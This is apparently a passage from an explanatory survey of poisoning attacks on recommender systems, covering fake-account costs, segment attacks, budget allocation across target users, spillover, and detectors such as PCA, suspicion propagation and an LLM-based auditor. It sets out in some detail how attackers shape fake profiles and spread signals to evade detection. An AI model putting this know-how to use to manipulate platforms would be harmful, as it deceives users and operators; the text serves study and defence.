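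SUI-Attack also shifts most of the cost from running the attack to getting the data. It assumes that the attacker has all the ratings, which Huang and Li say she can crawl on many services. Under the assumptions used for the book, a single account costs $2.24, and the data could easily cost a hundred times as much. Relying on one account is also risky. If half of all fake accounts survive until training, an attacker with only one has a 50% chance of losing it before then, whereas with 50 she would almost certainly have some left.

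### Listeners who coordinate

The cost is very different if the users are real. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, considered fans who agree to promote a new song by an artist they like. Each fan adds the song to an existing playlist and changes nothing else, so the playlist remains worth listening to. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest songs to add to a playlist, trained it on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists, and simulated the fans by editing some of those playlists.

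They measured success by amplification:

$$\text{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of training playlists that the fans edit, and $S(\alpha)$ is the share of test playlists for which the model then recommends the song. $S(0)$ is zero because the song is new. An amplification of 1 means the song's share of recommendations equals its share of the training data.

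The effect depended heavily on where the fans put the song. Always putting it in the same position near the start achieved almost nothing. Small groups did best by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so the model has little data on what follows it, and one example can be enough to make it recommend the fans' song next.

When the group controlled 0.025 percent of the playlists, or about 250, amplification reached 25, roughly 40 times that of an average song that was equally rare. The model therefore recommended the song for about 0.6 percent of the test playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also report amplification of up to 25 with as few as 60 playlists, which would mean the model recommended the song for about 0.15 percent of the test playlists. These effects are impressive for so little data, but the song still reaches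 few people. To reach about a fifth of the playlists, the group had to control 2 percent of the data, or 20,000 playlists, and use a different strategy that places the song before popular ones.

The fans need little information because they only have to know which songs are rare. A group with 1 percent of the playlists that could also see another 1 percent of the data achieved about 30 percent of the amplification possible with full information. When it used Spotify's public play counts instead, it achieved over 85 percent, even though the counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017. A play count sums up all listeners' behaviour in one public number, whereas the attacks that Aiolli and colleagues built from crawled pages relied on scattered individual ratings.

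Most of the execution cost also disappears. The fans have verified accounts and years of ordinary listening, so the operator has less reason to remove them, and nobody has to buy accounts or invent filler. The organiser still has to recruit people and get them to follow the plan. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave the app that would coordinate the fans to future work, so it is unknown how many would take part. The strategy allows only one insertion because few people would fill their playlists with 50 songs chosen by an optimiser.

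Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present this strategy as a way for little-known artists to gain exposure, and its side effects were small. Even for groups with more than 3 percent of the playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the new recommendations displaced a song that suited the playlist. But the model handles a fan's playlist the same way as one from somebody who controls thousands of accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that such a person could use the strategy for private gain. Popular artists could use it too, and would find participants much more easily than the unknown musicians it is meant to help.

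## How is an attack aimed at a chosen group of users?

A recommendation helps a seller only if the person who sees it might buy. Suppose a bookshop has 10,000 users, 500 of whom read children's fantasy. When the author's fantasy book appears in their lists, 4 percent of the fantasy readers buy it, compared with 0.1 percent of other users. A broad attack that gets the book into a tenth of all lists reaches 1,000 people and sells about three copies. A narrow attack that reaches only 200 fantasy readers sells eight. The hit ratio over all users is 10 percent for the broad attack and 2 percent for the narrow one, so an attacker who relied on that measure would choose the broad attack even though it sells fewer copies.

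### The segment attack

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Segment-based injection attacks against collaborative filtering recommender systems*, examined attacks on users with similar tastes and found them highly effective against both user-based and item-based methods. The attacker builds each fake profile in three steps:

1. She picks an audience and a few items that this audience loves, such as *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings* for the fantasy book. These selected items get the top rating.
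2. She gives the target item the top rating too.
3. She adds randomly chosen filler items and gives them all the lowest rating.

The selected items only have to be popular with one group, unlike the bestsellers in a bandwagon attack. An attacker needs very little knowledge of the system to find the selected items. For a test with horror films, Williams and colleagues took the titles from public lists on the web.

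The one-star filler ratings are meant to work against the item-based method. In the earlier *Star Wars* example, 50 genuine users gave the target film and *Star Wars* a similarity of −0.2, and ten fake profiles with a mean rating of 3.6 raised it only to 0.14. If each of the ten profiles instead gives five stars to the target and five selected films, including *Star Wars*, and one star to 44 filler films, its mean drops to 1.48. Its fives are then 3.52 above the mean, so it adds 3.52², or 12.4, to the numerator instead of 1.96. The similarity becomes (−10 + 124)/(50 + 124), or about 0.65. Each filler film's rating is 0.48 below the profile's mean, so the product for that film and the target is negative, which lowers the similarity between the two films.

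The target's nearest neighbours are now the selected films, which are one group's favourites. Random and average profiles couldn't create this link. An item-based recommender predicts a user's rating of the target from that user's ratings of its neighbours, so the predicted rating rises for people who love the selected films but not for people who dislike them.

Williams and colleagues used MovieLens 100K and five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Users counted as in-segment if they had given at least three of these films four or five stars. An attack size of 1 percent, or about ten profiles, raised item-based predictions for in-segment users by 0.6 stars, and user-based predictions by more. The effect averaged over all users was unremarkable. The average and bandwagon attacks, with 15 times as many profiles, had shifted item-based predictions by less than 0.6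 stars across users in general.

The test shows that the attack reaches people who love the selected films, but not that they would want the target film. Williams and colleagues chose their 50 target films at random, so most were probably not horror films. They published figures only for prediction shifts, though they said that hit ratios confirmed the results. On a service that records only clicks, the attack can't use the contrast between ratings of five and one that made it so effective against the item-based method.

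### Dividing the budget between users

A segment attack builds every fake profile around the same few items that the targeted users like, but some of those users are much harder to influence than others. In *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Li, Di and Chen criticised earlier attacks for concentrating on users with little inclination towards the target item, and designed DADA to favour users who are easier to influence.

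Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, wanted to do better than either extreme. In marketing, uplift is the difference that an offer makes to a customer's purchases. Here the offer is a number of fake profiles modelled on a particular user, and the result is her chance of finding the target item in her top K. Their method, Uplift-guided Budget Allocation (UBA), estimates a response curve $Y_u(t)$ for each user $u$ in the target group $G$, which gives that chance for $t$ fake profiles. It then solves

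$$\max_{t}\; \sum_{u \in G} Y_u(t_u) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{u \in G} t_u \le N$$

with $N$ as the total number of fake profiles. UBA decides only how many profiles each user gets. An existing attack fills them in.

Suppose an attacker has four profiles and two target users, and neither user will see the item without an attack. With one, two, three and four profiles, user A's chance of seeing it is 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, and user B's is 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.48.

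| Profiles for A | Profiles for B | A's chance | B's chance | Expected number of users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Splitting the four profiles evenly between A and B yields 0.40. A greedy attacker assigns one profile at a time to whoever gains most from it. She gives the first to B, who gains 0.3 while A gains nothing, and then gives B the other three as well, for a total of 0.48. The best allocation gives all four to A, but she misses it because she never discovers that A responds to the fourth profile.

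With two users, an attacker can list every option. With 50 users and up to six profiles each, there are about $10^{42}$ combinations, even before she discards those that exceed her budget. Dynamic programming avoids the list by adding one user at a time. If $F_j(b)$ is the best total for the first $j$ users with $b$ profiles, and $H$ is the most that any user may receive, then

$$F_j(b) = \max_{0 \le t \le \min(b, H)} \big( F_{j-1}(b - t) + Y_j(t) \big)$$

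For each number of profiles the next user might get, the program looks up the best way to allocate the remaining profiles among the users it has already considered. Allocating a budget of 100 profiles among 50 users takes about 35,000 additions.

The UBA formula leaves out the risk that accounts won't survive until training, and the best allocation in the example is very sensitive to it. If each account has only a 50 percent chance of surviving, as in the earlier cost example, all four of A's profiles survive one time in 16, and the expected result falls from 0.80 to 0.05. Giving all four to B would then yield an expected 0.37, because even one surviving profile has some effect.

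### Estimating the response curves

UBA can estimate the curves by simulation. The attacker gives every target user the same number of fake profiles, trains a surrogate model on the resulting data, and records which users have the target item in their top K. She repeats this about ten times with different random seeds. If each user gets three profiles and the item is in Ann's top K in four of ten runs, her estimated chance with three profiles is 0.4. The attacker does the same for every other number of profiles up to the cap, which Wang and colleagues usually set to six.

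One run on MovieLens-1M took between 52 and 64 minutes, depending on the attack that filled in the profiles. Sixty runs would take more than two days one after another, though they can run in parallel. The estimates are also rough, because each point uses only ten runs. In one of the paper's examples, a third profile increases a user's chance by 0.2, a difference of two runs. Because the optimiser favours large jumps, it will tend to pick users whose estimates are too high by luck.

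The alternative takes about a minute and needs no surrogate. It counts the three-step paths from Ann to the target item in the graph of users and items linked by clicks. Such a path goes from Ann to an item she clicked, on to another user who clicked it, and from there to the target:

$$\text{paths}(u,i) = \sum_{v \text{ who clicked } i} (\text{number of items that } u \text{ and } v \text{ both clicked})$$

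Suppose Ann has clicked two Harry Potter books and a cookbook. Two other people have clicked a fantasy book that Ann hasn't. One of them also clicked both Harry Potter books, and the other clicked the cookbook, so three paths connect Ann to the fantasy book through shared clicks. A fake profile that copies Ann's three clicks and adds the fantasy book creates three more paths.

Wang and colleagues estimate the chance as $\alpha \cdot \text{paths}^{\beta}$, with both constants set to 1 by default. Each further copy of Ann adds the same number of paths, so with these defaults her curve is a straight line. A straight line can't represent user A, who responds only to the fourth profile. The optimiser will give the users with the most clicks to copy as many profiles as the cap allows.

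The evidence that path counts predict scores is also weaker than it looks. The rank correlations are at least 0.998, but Wang and colleagues first sorted the user-item pairs into 50 groups and averaged each group. This removes most of the variation between individuals, and the attacker has to choose between individuals. Their mathematical argument also assumes that the cube of the average number of links per user or item is much smaller than the number of items. On MovieLens-1M, the average is about 118, so its cube is over 400 times the number of items, which is 3,702. The proof therefore doesn't support using path counts on that dataset, though they may still be useful there.

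### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues attacked LightGCN with 100 fake profiles, using matrix factorisation as the surrogate model. The attacker could see 20 percent of the interactions. The target group usually had 50 users, each with one to nine interactions in the target item's category. On MovieLens-1M, where the average user has 95 recorded likes, such users have only a passing interest in the genre. The researchers deliberately chose users who were hard to reach, whereas a seller would probably start with more interested customers.

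The table shows the share of target users who have the item in their top ten when Tang and colleagues' attack fills in the profiles. The even split is only approximate because it assigns profiles to target users at random.

| Dataset and target item | Aimed at all users | Aimed at the group, roughly even split | UBA with path counts | UBA with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, popular | 2% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
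| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 2% | 38% | 44% | 58% |
| Yelp, popular | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Yelp, unpopular | 6% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Amazon games, popular | 28% | 58% | 66% | 72% |
| Amazon games, unpopular | 28% | 64% | 74% | 82% |

On MovieLens and Amazon, most of the gain came from targeting the group, and dividing the budget carefully added less. On Yelp, which has 54,632 users, targeting alone achieved nothing, and even the best version of the attack reached only five to seven of the 50 targeted users.

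Wang and colleagues also combined UBA with two other attacks. Across all three attacks and six targets, UBA with simulation beat the even split in all 18 comparisons. UBA with path counts won 15, tied two and lost one. Some of these margins are tiny, and one person in the group of 50 changes the hit ratio by 2 percentage points. The paper describes the results as averages over five runs, but every hit ratio in its main comparison equals a whole number of people out of 50, which would rarely happen with averages. I therefore trust the direction of the results more than their exact sizes.

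The segment attack reached at most 4 percent of target users on MovieLens and Yelp, and up to 16 percent on Amazon. This was a weak test of the original idea because the victim models were trained on likes. Ratings of three stars or below were converted to 0, so the one-star filler would have lost its effect.

UBA also worked against plain matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering, but hit ratios were much lower on matrix factorisation, even though the surrogate model used it too. Wang and colleagues suspect that more complex models fit the fake clicks more closely. More data helped the attacker modestly. For the popular MovieLens film, UBA with simulation reached 22 percent of the target group when the attacker saw a tenth of the interactions and 34 percent when she saw four-fifths.

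Two detectors that remove suspected fake accounts before training reduced the attack's effect. PCA detects groups of suspiciously similar accounts, and FAP treats accounts as more suspicious if they share items with other suspicious accounts. On the popular MovieLens film, PCA cut the success rates of the two UBA versions from 24 and 26 percent to 20–22 percent, and FAP cut them to 10–12 percent. The even split's rate fell to 14 percent under PCA and 8 percent under FAP, so after FAP, careful allocation reached only one or two more people than the even split. Wang and colleagues suggest that UBA's profiles may be harder to detect because they go to users with more interest in the item, but these figures are too small to confirm or rule that out.

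### Spillover onto other users

A fake profile modelled on Ann also resembles everyone who shares her tastes. Copying her three clicks adds two paths to the fantasy book for any user who clicked both Harry Potter books, and one for any user who clicked the cookbook. If Ann's profile contains bestsellers, the attack reaches many other users. Leaving the bestsellers out would limit this but make the copy less like Ann.

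Matrix factorisation makes the problem easy to see, because every user's score depends on the same target vector. Let Ann's vector be (0.6, 0.8), Ben's (0.8, 0.6) and Cara's (0.8, −0.6). If the attack moves the target's vector by (0.3, 0.4), Ann's score rises by 0.50, Ben's by 0.48 and Cara's by 0. There is no way to give Ann the full increase at this cost and leave Ben alone, because their vectors point almost the same way. An attacker with only a few dimensions to work with can't spare thousands of different outsiders. (Retraining also moves the users' vectors, so this is a simplification.)

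The same difficulty should arise in federated recommenders, where each user's device keeps that user's vector and sends a server only updates to the item vectors and the shared model. *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning* (2025) aims at a chosen group of users in such a system, but all users still share the target item's vector.

Wang and colleagues also reported hit ratios over all users, from which we can estimate how many users outside the target group each attack reached. The figures below are for UBA with simulation and Tang and colleagues' attack.

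| Dataset and target item | Target users newly reached, out of 50 | All users newly reached | Outsiders newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, popular | 13 | 57 | 44 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 29 | 44 | 15 |
| Yelp, popular | 5 | 68 | 63 |
| Yelp, unpopular | 7 | 31 | 24 |
| Amazon games, unpopular | 41 | 998 | 957 |

The popular Amazon item is left out because its published figures show more users hit in the top ten than in the top 20, which is impossible. In four of the five remaining cases, the item was shown to more outsiders than target users. The attacks were still selective, since a target user on MovieLens was far more likely to see the item than an outsider. But the target group is so small that even a slight effect on outsiders reaches more people in total. On Amazon, the item reached nearly a third of all users. That dataset has only 3,179 users with about 12 interactions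 each, so 100 fake profiles are a large addition.

Spillover also happens inside the target group. In another MovieLens test, Wang and colleagues kept the 100 fake profiles but enlarged the group to 500 users. UBA with simulation reached 38 percent, or 190 people, none of whom had seen the item before the attack. At least 90 of them had no fake profile assigned to them. In UBA's formula, each person's chance of seeing the item depends only on the profiles assigned to that person, which is clearly wrong here. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles interfere with each other but leave measuring this to future work. An attacker who could account for it might need fewer profiles than UBA does.

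### Cost, visibility and averages

Narrow targeting saves money only if a few well-placed profiles can replace many carelessly placed ones. In the earlier cost example, each surviving account cost $4.48, so 100 would cost $448, excluding the cost of data. That comes to $34 for each target user reached with the popular MovieLens film, $11 with the unpopular Amazon item and $90 with the popular Yelp one. The author in our example would spend less by giving those users her $10 book. Targeting 50 reluctant users makes sense only if the product is worth much more per person, or if users outside the group are also potential customers.

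UBA also requires more knowledge, because the attacker must identify particular people and collect their histories. A segment attacker needs to know only the group's favourites, and ten profiles were enough to affect horror fans in general. For an ordinary seller, the older segment attack is more sensible on services that use star ratings.

A well-contained attack is less visible because it causes no sudden rise in the item's overall popularity and shows the item to few people who would find it odd. However, the fake accounts may become easier to spot, because six accounts that copy one person's history and add the same item look more alike than six modelled on different people.

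The operator's usual statistics may also not show the effect on the target group. The 13 target users reached on MovieLens raise the hit ratio over all 5,950 users by only 0.2 percentage points. Prediction shifts can also cancel out. If a segment attack raises predictions by 0.6 stars for the 10 percent of users who love horror and lowers them by 0.06 stars for everyone else, the average shift is almost zero. Suppose a lender targets a service with a million users, pushing an expensive loan to the 2,000 who have been reading about debt. If all of them see it, the overall hit ratio is 0.2 percent, and a measure of average recommendation quality would barely change.

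Researchers can avoid this by reporting results separately for the intended audience, as *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* did for in-segment users. An operator doesn't know which audience the attacker chose, and it may be narrower than any group of readers. Some newer attacks take effect only after a user has viewed a particular item, and others target a single software agent. Checking many groups helps but produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unaffected groups would flag about ten out of every 1,000 for each product the operator checks.

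## What does it take to go undetected?

An operator who doesn't know which audience an attacker chose can still look for her accounts. Fake data does more damage the longer it stays in the system, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the attacker wants those accounts to go undetected. But "undetectable" can mean four different things:

- Fake profiles match real ones statistically.
- A given detector misses them.
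- People who review them take them for real.
- The effect on recommendations raises no alarm.

A perfect statistical match would also fool any detector or reviewer with access to the same data. Short of that, an attack can evade one kind of check and be caught by another. If fifty fake accounts each list a plausible set of novels plus the same children's fantasy book, a reviewer who reads them one at a time may pass all fifty, while a program that compares them finds the shared book at once. Crude accounts can also go unnoticed if the operator watches only the overall quality of recommendations. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on MovieLens-1M, and on average the hit ratio for films that users had actually chosen fell only from 34.65 to 34.34 percent.

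Research on adversarial images often uses a single test of whether a change would go unnoticed, which is that no pixel may change by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. An attacker can check that limit herself, but she can't be sure how well a fake profile blends in with real users because she sees only part of their data. The limit also applies to one image at a time, whereas the operator of a recommender system can combine evidence from fifty profiles that each look normal alone.

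### Distances and false alarms

Suppose a bookshop sorts its accounts by how many obscure titles they contain:

| | Few | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accounts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Fake accounts | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here it is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. This is also the widest possible gap between the share of fakes that a detector based on this table catches and the share of real accounts it wrongly flags. Flagging every account with many obscure titles achieves this gap, since it catches 50 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the real accounts.

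The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the example it is 0.18. If real and fake accounts are equally common, this means an account's category gives, on average, 0.18 bits of information about whether the account is real or fake.

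Both measures depend on how the operator describes a profile. Reducing profiles to a few features can hide differences but never create them, so a small distance on those features doesn't show that the whole profiles are similar. Measuring the distance between whole profiles isn't practical, because nearly every real profile is unique and even two random halves of the real users would seem to have nothing in common.

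The distances also ignore how rare fake accounts are. Precision and recall, the usual measures of a detector, bring this in:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fakes flagged}}{\text{all accounts flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fakes flagged}}{\text{all fakes}}$$

If the bookshop has 10,000 accounts and 100 are fake, the rule above flags 50 fakes and 990 real customers. Recall is 50 percent but precision is 4.8 percent, so an operator who deleted every flagged account would lose about 20 customers for each fake removed. If half of all accounts were fake, the same rule would have a precision of 83 percent. Many experiments report recall and the false alarm rate, which is the share of real users wrongly flagged. When fakes are rare, a false alarm rate that sounds low can still mean very poor precision.

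### What the main detectors look for

The early detectors computed a few numbers for each profile and looked for odd values. Williams and colleagues designed two such features to catch the segment attack. One measures how far a user's ratings are from each item's mean $\bar r_i$, divided by the item's number of ratings $n_i$:

$$\text{WDA}_u = \sum_i \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

One detection feature divides each rating's deviation from the item's mean by the number of ratings the item has. A rating two stars above the mean adds 0.2 if the item has ten ratings and 0.004 if it has 500, so unusual opinions about obscure items count most. Another feature is the gap between the average of a profile's top ratings and the average of its other ratings. A segment attack gives fives to the target and selected items and ones to everything else, so the gap is 4. A real user whose top ratings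 are fives and whose other ratings average 3.3 has a gap of 1.7. Related detectors measure how closely a profile correlates with its nearest neighbours, since a profile designed to be a neighbour to every user may correlate unusually closely.

Williams and colleagues trained a decision tree, which sorts profiles by a series of yes-or-no tests, on segment attacks aimed at one audience and tested it on attacks aimed at another. At an attack size of 1 percent, it caught all nine fakes and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 real users, for a precision of about 93 percent. The paper says the data was split between training and testing, but the published counts cover all 943 MovieLens users, so the tree may have seen some of them during training.

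Features like these depend on the operator knowing what form the attack takes. Williams also tested his detectors against disguised attacks, which add noise to the ratings, shift a profile's ratings up or down, or move the target's rating away from the extreme. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* deals with attackers who rate the target only somewhat above or below its average. A target rated 4 is no longer among the items the profile rates 5, so the gap feature counts it with the filler.

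Bhaskar Mehta's *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) aimed to detect fake profiles without training examples and with higher precision than earlier detectors. One resulting method uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarising many variables by a few combinations of them. It treats each user as a variable and looks for a group of users so closely correlated that the summary could omit most of them. Ten profiles form 45 pairs, so if fake profiles have an average correlation of 0.5 and real ones 0.05, the correlations add up to 22.5 for ten fake profiles and 2.25 for ten real ones.

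The PCA method needs to know how many accounts to remove, and early tests gave it the true number of fakes, which an operator wouldn't know. If it removes 5 percent of accounts when only 1 percent are fake, at most 20 percent of the accounts it removes can be fake. It also assumes that fake profiles resemble one another. In *Effective Diverse and Obfuscated Attacks on Model-Based Recommender Systems*, Cheng and Hurley (2009) designed an attack on recommenders that group users into clusters. The attack's profiles had low similarity to each other, and Cheng and Hurley could easily disguise them from PCA while keeping the attack effective. In Li and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, a PCA detector caught 75 percent of bandwagon profiles but none of the profiles from four newer attacks that use machine learning, and it wrongly flagged about 17 percent of real users.

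*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) detects fake accounts without assuming how attackers fill in their profiles. It starts from a few accounts known to be fake and treats the items they reviewed as more suspicious, then the other accounts that reviewed those items, and so on. This method, called FAP, is the detector that more than halved UBA's success on MovieLens.

Suspicion propagation assumes that fake profiles share more items with each other than with real users. If 50 fakes and ten customers have reviewed a book, most of its reviewers are fake. But the same 50 fakes make up only 1 percent of the reviewers of a bestseller that 5,000 customers have reviewed, so little suspicion spreads through it. On Amazon clothing data, Li and colleagues found that the method caught 95 percent of random-attack profiles but only 27 percent of those from PoisonRec, the attack that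 learns from a live system. They don't explain the drop, but one guess is that PoisonRec's profiles shared more items with real customers.

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical Attack Detection*, modelled how both real users and attackers fill in profiles. Their approach leads to a likelihood-ratio test, which flags a profile $x$ if this ratio exceeds a threshold:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{fake})}{P(x \mid \text{real})}$$

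A likelihood ratio test compares how probable a profile is under a model of fake profiles and under a model of real ones. If both models are correct, no other test with the same false alarm rate catches more fakes. In MovieLens 100K, a film with five ratings appears in about 0.5 percent of real profiles. If an attacker fills each fake profile with a random 3 percent of the catalogue, the film appears in 3 percent of the fake profiles, so finding it in a profile multiplies the odds that the profile is fake by nearly 6. Five such films would multiply the odds by about 5,800 if they were independent evidence, raising them from 1 to 99 to roughly 59 to 1. The real evidence is weaker because people who rate one obscure film tend to rate others.

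Attackers can remove most of this evidence by choosing popular filler items. Hurley and colleagues found that effective attacks could evade every detector published by then, including PCA, but that a more carefully designed statistical test could catch them. They left open whether effective profiles could be statistically identical to real ones.

### Influence against disguise

In the strictest sense, they can't. Let $q$ be the share of real profiles that contain the target item, $f$ the share of fake profiles that do, and $a$ the share of all accounts that are fake. The attack raises the target's share of the whole table by $a(f - q)$. The difference $f - q$ can't exceed the total variation distance between fake and real profiles, so

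$$\text{rise in the share} = a\,(f - q) \le a \cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

The same limit applies to any other property of a profile, such as containing both the target and a Harry Potter book. If the fakes match the real profiles exactly, the distance between them is zero and the share of profiles with each property doesn't change, apart from chance. A fake profile that helps the target therefore has to add something unusual about the target.

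The attacker can spread that unusual signal over more accounts. Suppose the target has ten clicks among 10,000 real users, and she wants 50 more. She can open 50 accounts that all click it, or 1,000 accounts of which one in 20 clicks it. The second option reduces the distance, measured by clicks on the target alone, from almost 1 to about 0.05. It also raises the cost from $224 to $4,480, at the earlier assumed price of $4.48 per surviving account.

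This disguise works against a detector that looks at the accounts as a whole. But an operator who looks only at accounts that clicked the target will find that 50 of the 60 are fake in both cases, because the other 950 fakes didn't click it. Spreading the signal over more accounts therefore doesn't hide an unusual rise in the item's own numbers.

Whether the rise looks unusual depends on how much the item's numbers normally vary. If clicks arrive independently, a book that averages ten a month typically varies by about three, so 50 extra clicks in a month are conspicuous. A book that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, so 50 extra clicks look ordinary, but they could still lift it above a rival with 1,040. The trade-off therefore constrains an attacker much more when her item is obscure than when it is popular and already close to entering many lists. A new book is also easier to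 push unnoticed, because it has no past numbers to compare against and a genuine launch also brings a burst of activity.

She can also spread the clicks over time. Fifty clicks over a year add about four a month to the obscure book, barely more than its normal monthly variation. But over the whole year, the total rises from an expected 120 to 170, an increase of more than four times the typical yearly variation of about 11. An operator who checks yearly totals could notice this, but might still think the book is slowly gaining readers.

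The inequality limits how much the data changes but not how much the recommendations do. An attacker needs a smaller anomaly in the data if she finds places where the model has little other data, as the fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's study did by placing a new song after a rare one.

Reducing the signal in each profile can also weaken an attack by more than extra accounts can make up. Williams and colleagues hoped that avoiding detection would force attackers to use less biased profiles, and so to inject more of them, which would make the attack conspicuous again. But for some recommenders, more profiles don't help. Under the user-based method, a fake profile with a mean rating of 3.6 adds 1.4 to the prediction if it rates the target 5, but only 0.4 if it rates the target 4. Because the method averages over neighbours, a user whose own mean is 3.6 will never get a prediction above 4.0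 from profiles that rate the target 4, however many the attacker adds.

Other disguises barely weaken the attack. Cheng and Hurley's fake profiles evaded PCA detection without losing their effect because they didn't need to resemble one another to influence the recommender. A detector is much harder to evade when it looks for something the attack needs, most clearly extra activity around the target.

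### An audit of what the items mean

All these detectors treat items as numbers. SemanticShield also uses item titles and descriptions, on the theory that a profile built for its mathematical effect may make little sense as one person's tastes.

SemanticShield starts with two filters that take little compute. One uses PCA to find users who are unusually similar to another user, and the other finds users with a high share of unpopular items. SemanticShield treats anyone who passes both as real. For everyone else, a language model classifies the account as real or fake based on the user's list of items and guidance on how real users of that service behave.

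Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, for this audit. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as SemanticShield's auditor, with a heavier penalty for missing a fake user than for flagging a real one. They added one fake user for every 100 real ones and tested six attacks: random, bandwagon, GTA, PoisonRec, PipAttack and CLeaR. The table shows averages over the six. Precision is calculated from the other two columns, assuming the same ratio of fake to real users.

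| Detector | MovieLens-1M: fakes found | Real users flagged | Precision | Amazon clothing: fakes found | Real users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1% | 26.4% | 31.7% | 1% |
| Suspicion propagation | 95.0% | 1.6% | 37% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Filters and Llama-3-70B | 92.7% | 0.72% | 56% | 91.6% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% |

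On a third dataset, of news articles, SemanticShield found 99.4 percent of the fakes and flagged 0.24 percent of real users, for a precision of 81 percent. These results are excellent, but precision depends on how common fakes are. With one fake for every 1,000 real users, precision on the clothing data would fall to 16 percent. On a service with 100 million users, a false alarm rate of 0.51 percent would wrongly flag 510,000 people. Many of them would probably have unusual tastes, because a high share of unpopular items is enough to trigger an audit.

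The comparison also puts the propagation method at a disadvantage. SemanticShield's detection rates are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that each test had 60 fake users, even on the news data, where 1 percent of the full 50,000 users would be 500. With about 6,000 real users per test, the propagation method's figures imply that it flagged roughly 150 accounts every time. Even if it found all 60 fakes, at least 90 of the flagged accounts were false alarms, so flagging fewer accounts might have given it much better precision.

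SemanticShield had also trained on examples of the same six attacks, so its results on two attacks it wasn't trained on, GOAT and FedRecAttack, are a better test. It found between 96.7 and 100 percent of those fake users and flagged at most 0.51 percent of real ones, which is good evidence that it learned more than the six patterns. However, Li and colleagues gave every fake user the same number of interactions, equal to the average for real users. Real profiles vary widely in length, so the model may have learned to use profile length as well as meaning to identify fakes. A test with fakes of varying lengths would settle this.

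None of the eight attackers adapted to the audit, and they did not include CopyAttack, which borrows real people's profiles. A borrowed list of books already reflects one person's taste. The selected items in a segment attack are also related by design, so choosing items that belong together may reduce an attacker's influence very little. The audit is probably strongest against optimised attacks that choose filler items without regard to what they are.

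Li and colleagues report no running time or price. An average MovieLens-1M profile has about 166 films, so at an assumed 20 tokens (word fragments) per film, the model must process over 3,000 tokens per audit. If the filters passed 5 percent of 100 million accounts to the model, one full check would take more than 16 billion tokens. The filters may be harder to scale than the model, since the PCA filter compares every pair of users. MovieLens-1M has about 18 million pairs, but 100 million users would form 5 quadrillion, so a large service would need a way to avoid comparing every pair.

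### What platforms can see

Besides an account's ratings, a platform may record when the account was opened, the speed and order of its clicks, and the device, network address, phone number, payment card and delivery address it used. Public research datasets usually omit nearly all of this. MovieLens includes the time of each rating, but a fake profile added in a simulation has no real timing to examine.

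Fifty fake profiles could match real ones perfectly in the ratings table and still be detected because they all came from one device within an hour. To avoid this, the attacker needs more devices, cards and time, which raises the cost of each account without increasing its effect on recommendations. Detection speed also matters. Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Online Reputation Fraud Campaign Detection in User Ratings* that fraudsters can open new accounts for their next attack, and that detectors that rely on historical data struggle to react promptly. Their system, FraudScan, instead looks for campaigns as ratings arrive.

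These signals produce errors too. Families share devices and cards, and students in one dormitory may share a network address. Fans who promote a song from their own accounts also have normal-looking device and payment records.

Platforms also lack the complete list of fake accounts that researchers have. An operator can estimate a detector's precision by investigating a sample of flagged accounts, but estimating recall requires knowing roughly how many fakes the detector missed. Planting test accounts would help measure recall, but only for attacks the operator has thought of.

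## Can one attack meet budget, target group and disguise together?

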